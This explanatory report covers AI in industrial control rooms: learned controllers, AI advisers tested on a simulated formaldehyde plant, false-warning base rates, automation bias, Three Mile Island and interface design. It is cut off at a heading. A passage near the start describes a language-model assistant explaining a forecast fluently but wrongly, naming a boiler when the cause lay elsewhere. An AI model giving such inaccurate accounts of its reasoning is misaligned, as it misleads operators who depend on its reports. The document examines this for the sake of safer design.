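The four kinds of system differ in how far an operator can see why they act, anticipate what they will do and put them right:

| System | What the operator can inspect | What the operator can predict | How people can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | Target, reading, valve position and gains | The direction of its response to a change | Change the target or gains, or move the valve by hand |
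| Model-predictive controller | Limits, costs and planned moves, if the screen shows them | The next few moves, from the plan | Change a limit or cost, repair the model, or turn it off |
| Learned controller | Readings, actions and outer limits, but no readable rule | Its usual behaviour in familiar conditions | Tighten the limits or turn it off; retrain it to change the rule |
| Language-model assistant or agent | Its text, the data it cites and a log of any actions | Little beyond the general kind of answer | Reject the advice or block the action; change its instructions, data or model |

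The first new difficulty is that nobody wrote the learned controller's rule. Engineers wrote the reward and built the simulator, but training produced the policy, usually as a large set of numbers. Engineers can feed the policy different readings and record what it does, much as they might study an experienced operator. The checks at Yokkaichi worked this way. Such checks can reveal strange behaviour in the cases people think to try. With a PID controller, an engineer can read the formula and know what it will do in every case.

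Operators also find it harder to see when a learned controller has become unreliable. When a PID controller runs out of capacity, the screen shows a fully open valve. A learned controller calculates an action for any readings it receives, including those far outside its training data. If the tank's simulator covered inflows from 15 to 28 cubic metres an hour, the controller will still select a valve position at 35, and the screen will not show that this position is untested.

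Engineers could add an alarm for readings outside the training range, but this would miss unfamiliar combinations of readings. If high inflows in the simulator always came with warm liquid, a high inflow of cold liquid is new even though each reading is within its range. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", so an operator would need to know the limits of that ability.

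Retraining creates another problem, because operators learn what to expect from a controller largely by watching it. If an engineer raises the gain *P* from 10 to 12, the valve responds a fifth more strongly to the present error, and the operator can expect that under all conditions. A retrained controller might behave exactly as before all summer and differently on the first cold night. Operators would then be relying on outdated knowledge with no sign that anything had changed. This problem has hardly come up at Yokkaichi, because the companies kept the same model even after modifying the plant. The supplier of a language model can cause a similar change by replacing the model behind an assistant whose screen looks the same.

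Language models can mislead operators in a way the other systems cannot, by explaining themselves fluently but wrongly. A PID controller, for example, offers no explanation. Suppose an assistant predicts that the steam pressure will drop because a boiler is losing output. The forecast may come from a separate statistical program that has found a pattern linked to the time of day, while the language model added the boiler because old shift logs often mention one. If the pressure then drops because a valve has failed, the forecast was correct, but the explanation gave neither the cause of the drop nor the reason for the forecast. An operator who believes the explanation will send someone to the boiler instead of the valve.

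Much else predates AI. In 1983, Bainbridge was already describing human-written programs that operators could not check. Hidden faults and complacency also occur without AI. Yokkaichi, Fadhili and PUR-1 all used familiar safeguards, keeping conventional safety functions outside the AI. The main changes are that the old remedy of studying how the controller works is less effective, and that the machine can now take over diagnosis as well as valve control.

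### More plant for each operator

Besides saving steam, companies want AI to help them cope with the loss of experienced operators. Honeywell says its new product increases "the operator's scope of responsibilities" and lets less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. It presents this as an answer to retirements and a shortage of skilled staff. ENEOS Materials also gives the retirement of experienced people as a reason for its project. In nuclear power, Purdue University describes an idea for reducing costs in which staff in one control room would monitor several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away.

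Operators who take on more units with the help of AI could get less practice on each one. Suppose an operator runs one unit and deals with 100 disturbances a year. The company installs an agent that handles 90 per cent of them and gives the operator four such units. The operator now deals with 40 disturbances a year instead of 100, all of them ones the agent could not handle. That is ten for each unit, a tenth of the former practice.

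The number of units one person can supervise depends on the worst combination of failures that person must handle, and a fall in routine workload is a poor guide to that. The four units may share steam, electricity or cooling water, so one failure can upset them all, as the thunderstorm did at Milford Haven. If the same AI model runs in all four, a bad update or an unfamiliar condition can also affect them at once. The operator may then have four problems to diagnose in the time once available for one, in units that he or she knows less well.

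There is a reasonable case for the companies' plan. Experienced operators will retire whether or not a plant buys AI, and a newcomer with a good assistant may do better than a newcomer alone. An agent that stops small disturbances from growing could also reduce the number of emergencies. A company can get these benefits most easily if it keeps each operator's number of units the same and lets the operator use the time saved to learn the process. If it uses that time to add units, newcomers have less opportunity to gain the veteran's knowledge that the software is supposed to replace.

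## Do operators decide better with AI advice?

At Port Arthur, and for the first six months at Yokkaichi, the AI only gave advice, and operators decided what to do with it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement on a simulated chemical plant. People with an AI adviser dealt with the simpler faults faster but seemed to understand the plant less well.

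### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. The 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had plant diagrams, an alarm list and on-screen procedures. Twenty-five also had the adviser, a box on the screen that showed the fault, its possible consequences and the steps to take. The other 23 had to find the right procedure themselves.

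Each participant faced three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Nitrogen control:** The automatic control of the nitrogen supply to the methanol tank failed. A pump kept drawing methanol out, so the pressure fell unless the participant set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen source:** The main supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
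- **Cooling water:** A fault in the cooling system set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with it.

### How the adviser reached its advice

The adviser had two parts. The first was a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links readings, possible faults, actions and outcomes. The researchers built it mainly from the physical equations of the process, such as the one that relates the amount of gas in the tank to its pressure. The diagram predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

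The diagram detects faults from readings that contradict each other. When the nitrogen valve is on automatic, the flow should be about 4 cubic metres an hour. A much lower flow contradicts that setting unless the controller has failed, so the adviser reports a failed controller.

It then compared the possible actions by their expected utility:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) × *P*(*h* | *e*)

Here *a* is an action, *h* is a possible state of the plant, *e* is the set of readings, and *U* is the value of taking that action in that state. Suppose the readings make it 80 per cent likely that the controller has failed and 20 per cent likely that only the flow meter is wrong. Leaving the valve on automatic costs $1 million if the controller has failed and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is $800,000. Setting the flow by hand costs $50,000 if only the meter is wrong and nothing if the controller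 has failed. That expected loss is $10,000, so the adviser would recommend setting the flow by hand.

The diagram works with ranges, so it could only recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The second part, a model trained by reinforcement learning, picked an exact value (5.6 in the first scenario). The adviser showed this value only if it fell within the diagram's range. This check keeps out extreme values, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines both the range and which trained model picks the value.

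### Faster recovery, lower awareness

Participants with the adviser reacted to the first two faults sooner and recovered from them faster than those without it. The groups did not differ significantly on the third fault. The researchers also report better overall performance with the adviser, but they graded overall performance in the first two scenarios by recovery time, so this largely repeats the recovery result.

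The evidence that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload is weaker than the summary by Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggests. Participants rated six aspects of workload after each scenario. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser, and the total score did not differ. Heart rates were somewhat lower in the group with the adviser, but the difference was borderline, and the analysis did not account for natural differences in heart rate between people.

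The group with the adviser scored significantly lower on situation awareness when the researchers questioned participants during the task, using the Situation Present Assessment Method. The differences were largest for monitoring the plant and intervening in it, and the difference for planning was not significant. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the groups.

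Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the adviser. Those who had to work through the full procedure took longer but learned more about the situation. The researchers therefore recommend using the adviser when time is short and the ordinary procedures otherwise.

The explanation is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people understand less when they take in information without having to use it. But a second report on the experiment complicates it. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, looked at differences within the group that had the adviser. Participants who accepted more of its suggestions tended to have higher awareness scores, and those who strayed further from its recommended values had lower ones. If reliance were what reduced awareness, one would expect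 the reverse. Participants who faced more alarms also tended to score higher, so the group with the adviser may have scored lower partly because it had less trouble to follow. These are correlations among a few dozen people, and cannot settle the matter. (Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that the adviser increased awareness, but their own results show lower scores with it.)

Eye tracking showed that people used the same AI adviser in different ways, which a group average hides. Some looked almost only at its suggestions, some ignored them and followed the on-screen procedures, and some checked one against the other.

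The experiment is good evidence that correct advice helps inexperienced people handle faults faster when the adviser was built to recognise those faults, but it is weak evidence about a working control room. The researchers could not model the whole plant, so they built a separate small model for the third fault. A fault began one minute into every session, so there was no long quiet period in which the adviser could raise a false alarm. The researchers also did not switch the adviser off halfway or have it give a plausible wrong diagnosis, the two tests that matter most in the dispute about automation failures.

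### What sorted alarms did that AI did not

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared the adviser with simpler kinds of help. They divided 92 participants into four equal groups, each with one more form of support than the last, and analysed data from 87. They used the same plant and faults as in the 2024 experiment, and two of the groups appear to be people who took part in it, so the study is not an independent confirmation.

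Adding the adviser to sorted alarms and on-screen procedures again made participants faster on the first two faults. It also reduced the number of alarms, presumably because participants corrected the faults earlier. In the cooling-water scenario, only the simplest form of support, filtering out the less important alarms, significantly reduced the failure rate (p = 0.034). Neither on-screen procedures (p = 0.56) nor the AI adviser (p = 0.18) made a significant further difference.

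Even the result for alarms needs caution. The study made almost 100 such comparisons, and about five of them would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance if no form of support had any effect. The researchers also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the cooling-water scenario, and the models disagree:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---:|---:|
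| Paper procedures, unsorted alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, sorted alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, sorted alarms | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus the AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

In the first model, people did best with paper and sorted alarms, and slightly worse with the adviser. In the second, each addition helped. The second model used a single number for the effect of support, which treats the four arrangements as steps on one scale and makes it hard to represent a peak in the middle. This gives reason to doubt the steady improvement it shows, but with about 20 people in each group, the peak in the first model may also be due to chance.

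Amazu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a plant's own computer records could show that an operator was about to fail. Eye trackers and smartwatches can do some of this, but few operators would want to wear them every day. They used records of how many alarms occurred, how many displays the participant opened, how long the response took and similar measures. Their Bayesian network classified 89.5 per cent of cases correctly. It identified 78 per cent of the failures, and 84 per cent of the cases it classified as failures really were failures. The number of alarms and the scenario were the most informative measures, while the time a participant took to make the first move added no information.

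But the researchers counted alarms and displays over the entire scenario, so the model used information that would not be available while the operator was still working. It can distinguish a failed response from a successful one afterwards. An early warning would have to use data from the first few minutes alone, and it would also have a problem that affects every predictor of rare events.

### Why most warnings can be false

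Suppose a company divides its plant's operation into ten-minute periods, and a real upset follows 1 per cent of them. A predictor catches 90 per cent of these upsets and gives a false warning in 5 per cent of the other periods. In 10,000 periods, the results are:

| | Upset follows | No upset follows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

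Only 90 of the 585 warnings are true, or about 15 per cent. The predictor makes few mistakes in any one period, but there are so many uneventful periods that their false warnings outnumber the true ones. In general, if *p* is the share of periods before an upset, *d* the share of upsets detected and *f* the rate of false warnings, the share of warnings that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

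If the system caught every upset, the share of its warnings that are true would rise only to 17 per cent. To make half the warnings true, the engineers would have to cut the rate of false warnings from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Honeywell's published results from Port Arthur do not include the rate of false warnings.

The error predictor in the 2025 study would have the same problem. It did well partly because 28 per cent of the test cases were failures. If only 1 per cent of responses failed, and the predictor otherwise worked just as well, about 12 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

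The plant in the example gives its operator about four warnings in a twelve-hour shift, and three or four of them are false. If each warning takes ten minutes to check, the false ones take up more than half an hour. An operator with four such units would lose over two hours. The operator also learns that checking usually turns up nothing. An operator who dismissed every warning would be right 85 per cent of the time but would miss every upset the predictor had caught.

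The warnings are still useful. The chance of an upset is 1 per cent overall, but 15 per cent after a warning and about 0.1 per cent without one. The operator has to check six or seven warnings to find one real upset, which is worthwhile if it prevents a day's lost production. A warning alone is not a good reason to shut the plant down without checking.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

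An operator who treats such a warning as a 15 per cent chance of trouble has calibrated trust, which means relying on the automation as much as its accuracy in that situation deserves. An operator can trust the automation too much and follow bad advice, for example by sending someone to clear a tank's outlet because the adviser says it is blocked, although the flow meter plainly shows a surge in the inflow. An operator can also trust it too little and ignore good advice, for example by dismissing a correct diagnosis of a blocked outlet because the last three diagnoses were wrong.

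The first mistake is an example of automation bias, which means following automated advice, or failing to act without it, despite contrary evidence. FirstEnergy's operators came close to the second kind of error in 2003, when they received no alarms and were slow to believe callers who told them about lost power lines. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, but an operator can check the readings carefully and still give the machine's answer too much weight.

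If a company tells operators to distrust the adviser, they will follow fewer bad diagnoses but ignore more good ones. The adviser helps most when operators know when to trust it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 faults are familiar and 20 are not. The adviser correctly diagnoses 90 per cent of the familiar faults but only half of the unfamiliar ones, while the operator correctly diagnoses 75 per cent of each kind.

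| How the operator decides | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Always uses own judgement | 75 |
| Always follows the adviser | 82 |
| Follows it only on familiar faults | 87 |
| Follows it only on unfamiliar faults | 70 |

An operator and an AI adviser together can perform better or worse than either would alone. The operator has to recognise which faults fall outside the AI's training, and these may be unfamiliar to the operator too.

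It may also matter whether operators see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Their evidence comes mostly from programming, office work and other settings outside industry, and they argue for better design rather than report a trial. A plant could ask operators for their own diagnosis first, but during an alarm flood this would lose some of the speed that is the AI adviser's clearest benefit.

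### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary).

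People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people working with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and 2 points lower than the better of the two.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks:

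| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are poor at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. This would be a problem for the plan to give inexperienced operators an AI system with a veteran's knowledge. The newcomers would probably do better with the system than without it, but they would be the least able to notice its mistakes.

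A follow-up limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this too is only a correlation.

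How far this applies to a control room depends on the decision. If the law or the company requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is with people working alone, and AI advice helped them on average. The comparison with AI alone matters if the company is considering fully automating the decision. The formaldehyde experiment does not provide that comparison, because the researchers did not let the adviser run the plant by itself. But Abbas and colleagues found that participants who departed further from its recommended values took longer to recover, so the adviser might well have done better alone on those faults.

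The averages also leave out much of what matters in a plant. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers. An operator makes a series of linked decisions about a changing process, and can often correct a poor first move after seeing how the readings respond. But a company may keep an operator mainly for the one fault in a thousand that is new to the AI, and a test of average accuracy gives that fault almost no weight. The results also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how well any particular AI adviser will work. The comparisons also don't measure how years of taking advice affect people's skill.

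### Advice from language models

A limited search found no adequate trial from 2025 or 2026 in which plant operators worked with and without a language model's advice. The closest industrial studies either test the model or plan to test people using it. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for an experimental reactor-cooling rig. The model correctly flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows. The researchers conclude that the assistant can improve operators' decisions and reduce their mental load. However, the validation they describe assessed the model's answers, which help only if the operator reads them in time and judges them correctly.

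*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for the people who run one of the detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The assistant would only give advice at first, and the researchers plan to measure its accuracy and the operators' workload and trust. They would count manual interventions per shift and treat a fall as a sign of reduced workload. Operators who have stopped noticing faults would also intervene less, so the researchers would need to count missed faults too.

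Better tests are practical. Researchers used a replica of an electricity control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States for *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, and sought participants with substantial experience of grid operation. A trial of a language model in such a room could include long uneventful periods, false warnings and a few fluent but wrong diagnoses. Researchers could record separately how often operators followed bad advice and how often they ignored good advice.

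## What model of the system does an operator need to see?

To reject a fluent but wrong diagnosis, an operator must know something about the plant that contradicts it. That knowledge comes from the operator's mental model, which a screen can support by showing a system model, an explicit representation of how the plant or its automation works. Designers usually call this goal "transparency", but the word covers several things, and a screen can show one of them clearly while leaving the operator mistaken about another.

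### Faults that nobody foresaw

Operators learn to handle frequent events through practice. For rarer events that designers foresaw, operators have a procedure, an automatic response or an adviser. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) focuses mainly on events that neither operators nor designers expected, because operators then have to work out a response themselves.

Designers often choose what to put on a screen by listing possible faults and asking what an operator would need to know to diagnose each one. This method cannot cover faults that are not on the list. The adviser in the formaldehyde experiment had the same limit because its makers built it to recognise particular faults.

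Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from a plant that is working correctly, where engineers can write down how the readings are related. For example, the liquid entering a full pipe equals the liquid leaving it. Vicente and Rasmussen call these relationships constraints, and argue that a fault always breaks at least one of them, even if nobody has seen the fault before. An operator who can see the constraints can therefore notice that something is wrong without recognising the cause. Because nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the screen has to show every reading involved in the constraints that matter to the plant's goals.

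The argument came from safety research at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, which reviewed 29 serious cases in nuclear power and 100 accidents in air transport. The researchers concluded that the errors behind accidents arose in situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. Some industrial accidents, however, are of a kind that engineers had anticipated. They knew long before Buncefield that a tank could overflow, but the staff there had no way to recognise an overflow while the gauge was stuck. A display of constraints could help with that too.

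### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open. The Commission also found that the light had been added as a remedy after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

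A second reading also misled the operators. They judged how much water the whole system held by the water level in the pressurizer, a vessel that keeps the cooling system under pressure. Vicente and Rasmussen explain that this usually works but fails once the coolant boils. Steam then takes up room elsewhere in the system, so the level can stay high while the system loses water.

Whether water boils depends on both its temperature and its pressure. At 150 bar, about 150 times atmospheric pressure, water at 300°C is liquid. If the pressure falls to 70 bar, the boiling point drops to about 286°C, and the same water turns to steam without getting hotter. An operator who watches the two readings separately has to remember this relationship and apply it under stress.

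The operators believed that the system was too full and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the supply alone.

A sensor on the valve itself would have corrected the first mistake. For the second, Vicente and Rasmussen recommend a display that shows operators directly when the coolant has reached its boiling point. It could plot the coolant's temperature against the boiling point at the current pressure, so that operators see the gap close as the pressure falls.

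The accident also had causes that better displays would not have removed. The commission blamed poor training, and the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve behind it. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned of the danger in an internal memo, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

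### The process, the automation and the AI's reasons

The light at Three Mile Island gave correct information about the automation and none about the valve. Screens that include AI can cause the same confusion in more ways, because an operator may need to understand three different things:

- **The physical process:** where the material and energy are, and what the equipment is doing to them.
- **The automation:** whether a controller is on, what target it has, what it has just commanded and how much further it can go.
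- **The AI's reasons and uncertainty:** which readings led to its output, and how likely the output is to be wrong.

When a learned controller regulates the level of a tank, the operator may know that the level is steady and the inlet valve is opening, but not why. With a language-model assistant, the operator may get a page of reasons and still not know whether a valve is open.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that the word "transparency" has two opposite meanings. In human factors, automation is transparent if people can see into it, but in fields such as computer networking, it is transparent if it works so smoothly that people do not notice it. A supplier could therefore promise transparency and deliver automation that hides its workings from an operator who expected to see them.

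### From purpose to pipework

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø, developed the abstraction hierarchy, a way of deciding what a display of the process should contain. It describes a plant at several levels, usually five for process plants. The leaking tank from the earlier example shows how the levels differ. The tank sends 100 cubic metres an hour to the next unit, and a level controller opens the inlet valve further as the leak grows.

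| Level | What it describes | The tank five hours into the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | The next unit receives its 100 m³/h and the level is on target |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass and energy | 110 m³/h enters, 100 leaves and the contents do not change |
| Generalised function | Basic functions such as storing, pumping and heating | Supply and delivery work, but the tank is not storing all it receives |
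| Physical function | Equipment, its condition and its limits | The inlet valve passes 110 of a possible 120 m³/h |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | The tank, drain and pipes between the two flow meters |

Each level gives the reason for the one below it and the means of achieving the one above. The inlet valve is open (physical function) to keep mass in balance (abstract function), so that the next unit gets its feed (functional purpose). An operator can use these links to narrow a search. If the two meters are right, the missing 10 cubic metres an hour must be escaping between them, so the operator can send someone to search only that section. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which professional troubleshooters and nuclear operators reasoned in much this way, starting with functions and moving down to parts.

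Ordinary pipe diagrams mostly show the equipment and its readings, so the operator has to work out the balances that reveal the leak. Vicente and Rasmussen's method, ecological interface design, puts the higher levels on the screen as well. They call it ecological because it starts from the environment people work in as well as from the people.

The method has three principles, each supporting a different way of working. For practised movements, operators should act directly on what they see, for example by dragging a valve's setting instead of typing a command. For familiar situations, each cue on the screen should always correspond to the same condition in the process, which was not true of the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island. For new problems, the screen should show the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep the whole chain of causes in their heads.

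Vicente and Rasmussen want operators to be able to see a relationship instead of calculating it. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but some were badly wrong, and the spread of answers was over ten times as wide as for judgements by eye, which were seldom exact but always close. The experiment did not involve control rooms, but a large error is usually more dangerous there than a small one.

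### A display for the leaking tank

A display for the tank can follow the hierarchy from top to bottom. The top shows the tank's level and the flow to the next unit, each with its target. Both look normal five hours into the leak and will continue to until the inlet valve is fully open.

The middle of the display shows the mass balance. Two horizontal bars, drawn to the same scale, represent the inflow (top) and the outflow (bottom), and a line joins their right-hand ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. Five hours into the leak, the inflow bar reaches 110 and the outflow bar 100, so the line leans, which means that the level should be rising. A second line shows how fast the contents are actually changing, and the two lines should always coincide. Here the second line is vertical because the level is constant.

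The gap between the lines is the flow that the readings cannot account for:

missing flow = *inflow* − *outflow* − *A* × d*h*/d*t*

where *A* is the tank's floor area and d*h*/d*t* the rate at which the level is rising. If the floor area is 50 square metres, the missing flow is 110 − 100 − 50 × 0, or 10 cubic metres an hour. In a sound tank with the same flows, the level would rise by 0.2 metres an hour, and the missing flow would be 110 − 100 − 50 × 0.2, or zero. An operator who compared only the two flows could mistake a filling tank for a leaking one.

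At the bottom, the display shows the equipment. It gives the controller's command to the inlet valve separately from the valve's measured position, because the accident at Three Mile Island demonstrated that the two can differ. It also shows how far the valve is from its limit. The valve can admit another 10 cubic metres an hour, and the leak grows by 2 cubic metres an hour every hour, so the controller can compensate for another five hours. The operator now knows that the tank is losing liquid, that the controller's compensation masks the loss, and how long this can continue.

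The same balance would have exposed the frozen gauge at Buncefield if the pipeline flow had been on the same screen. If nothing was leaving the tank, the missing flow would have been the full 550 cubic metres an hour coming in. The staff could not have told from the display whether the tank was leaking or the gauge had stuck, but either was a reason to stop filling.

A mass balance reveals only faults that change the amount of material. If a supplier delivered the wrong liquid, the two lines would still coincide. Detecting other faults requires other balances, such as one for energy or for each chemical, and designers can include only the relationships they know. Vicente and Rasmussen accept this limit. Designers who use their method must still understand the plant, although they don't have to foresee every fault.

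### What meter errors do to the display

No flow meter is exact, so the two lines will seldom coincide even in a sound tank. If the errors of the two meters are independent, the error in the difference between the flows has a standard deviation of

√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the two meters' errors. With errors of 1 per cent, this comes to about 1.5 cubic metres an hour five hours into the leak, so the missing 10 stand out clearly. With errors of 5 per cent it comes to about 7.4, and the same 10 could easily be due to chance.

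An engineer might set an alarm to sound when the missing flow exceeds three standard deviations. Ignoring errors in the level reading, the alarm would typically sound at these times:

| Error of each meter | Leak when the alarm sounds (m³/h) | Hours after the leak began |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 23.4 | 11.7 |

Even the least accurate meters give an earlier warning than the low-level alarm, which would sound after about 14.5 hours. Accurate meters are still worth paying for, because with 5 per cent errors the warning comes only after the inlet valve has reached its limit.

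Random errors also cause false alarms. If the computer tested a fresh reading every minute, chance would push the missing flow over the limit about twice a day in a sound tank. Averaging an hour of readings before each test would greatly reduce these false alarms. But averaging does not remove a steady error. An inflow meter that always reads 3 per cent high will show about 3 cubic metres an hour missing from a sound tank, and operators will learn to ignore the missing flow. Engineers can measure this offset when they know the tank is sound and subtract it from the displayed value.

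A meter that drifts slowly is harder to deal with, because its error grows just as a leak does. The valve position can help distinguish the two. If liquid is escaping, the controller has to open the inlet valve further to hold the level. If only the inflow meter has drifted, the valve stays where it was, as long as the supply pressure is steady. Operators can make this check because the display shows both the balance and the equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen left open how well operators would cope with displays built on noisy readings.

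### What an AI agent should show

The tank display shows what is possible, whoever controls the tank. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) similarly describes ecological displays as showing the limits of safe action, whether a person or a machine is acting. Such a display does not show what a particular AI agent intends to do.

The best-known attempt to specify that information is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for people who work with military robots and software agents. It has three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Suppose an AI agent runs the leaking tank and, after five hours, proposes to cut the flow to the next unit from 100 to 90 cubic metres an hour. It would show the operator:

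- **Level 1, its goals and actions:** it is cutting the flow to 90 to keep the tank from running low.
- **Level 2, its reasoning:** 10 cubic metres an hour are missing, and the inlet valve is close to its limit.
- **Level 3, its predictions and uncertainty:** the valve will reach its limit in ten hours instead of five if the leak keeps growing at the same rate, and there is a one in five chance that a faulty meter is the real problem.

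The levels are useful as a checklist. If an agent shows only the first, the operator has to guess whether it is responding to the leak or to something else. If it shows the third, the operator can check its prediction against what happens. For example, if the valve reaches its limit after three hours, the prediction was wrong.

Skraaning and colleagues criticise the model as ambiguous and report that designers who use it have put the same kind of information at different levels. They also doubt that tests of the model have confirmed its benefits. The tank example shows how the levels can be confused, because the valve soon reaching its limit is both a prediction and the agent's reason for acting. A more basic difficulty is that the second level requires the agent to have reasons it can show. For a learned system, engineers have to find a way to produce those reasons.

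### Four ways to explain a learned system

Engineers can build a model whose workings people can understand, or they can build an opaque one and explain its outputs afterwards. According to Skraaning and colleagues, AI developers originally devised both approaches for their own use. Operators have different questions than developers do, and much less time.

An inherently interpretable model lets an operator predict what the system will do, in the current case and in others. For example, a short decision rule might report a leak if more than 5 cubic metres an hour are missing for half an hour and the inlet valve is further open than usual. The operator can check each condition on the screen. Such a rule misleads operators when it is easy to read but wrong. If two leaks in the training data happened to occur in the same cold winter, the rule might also require frost. Operators might accept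 this because frost does crack pipes, and then miss a leak in July.

Models that operators can easily understand may also be less capable. Skraaning and colleagues observe that the most intelligent systems have so far tended to be the hardest to understand. Mussi and colleagues, who study power grids, railways and air traffic, suggest dividing a large problem among smaller models or separating goals from detailed steps. In a grid, the AI might recommend reducing the load in one region by 20 per cent and list the local actions that would achieve it. Each piece is then easier to follow, although simple pieces can still interact unexpectedly.

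Feature attribution gives each reading a share of the credit for a model's output. The shares depend on the method. Suppose a model reports a leak if either the missing flow or the valve position is abnormal, and both are abnormal. One method removes each reading in turn and gives both zero credit because the output does not change. Another, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages each reading's effect over the orders in which the readings could be added, and gives each of them half. Both calculations are correct, but an operator who saw only the first would conclude that neither reading mattered. Attributions also describe what influenced the model, which may differ from what caused the problem in the plant.

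A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to reach another conclusion. For the tank, it might be that the model would not have reported a leak if the inlet valve had been less open. This can help an operator see how close a decision was, but the operator may mistake it for an instruction. Closing the valve a little would make the report disappear, but the tank would still be leaking, and its level would now fall. A counterfactual can also describe physically impossible conditions, such as the same flows and a constant level with no leak.

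Stated uncertainty helps an operator judge how far to rely on an adviser. An adviser's figure of 80 per cent is well calibrated if the adviser is right in 80 out of every 100 cases in which it gives that figure. But the figure can still mislead the operator about a particular case. Suppose the adviser gives it for 100 faults, 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar, and is right about 77 of the familiar ones and 3 of the unfamiliar ones. The figure is well calibrated overall, but the operator should expect the adviser to be right about only 30 per cent of unfamiliar faults. A language model's statement that it is 80 per cent sure deserves even more caution, because the model may simply have produced a likely piece of text.

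### When the explanation does not match the computation

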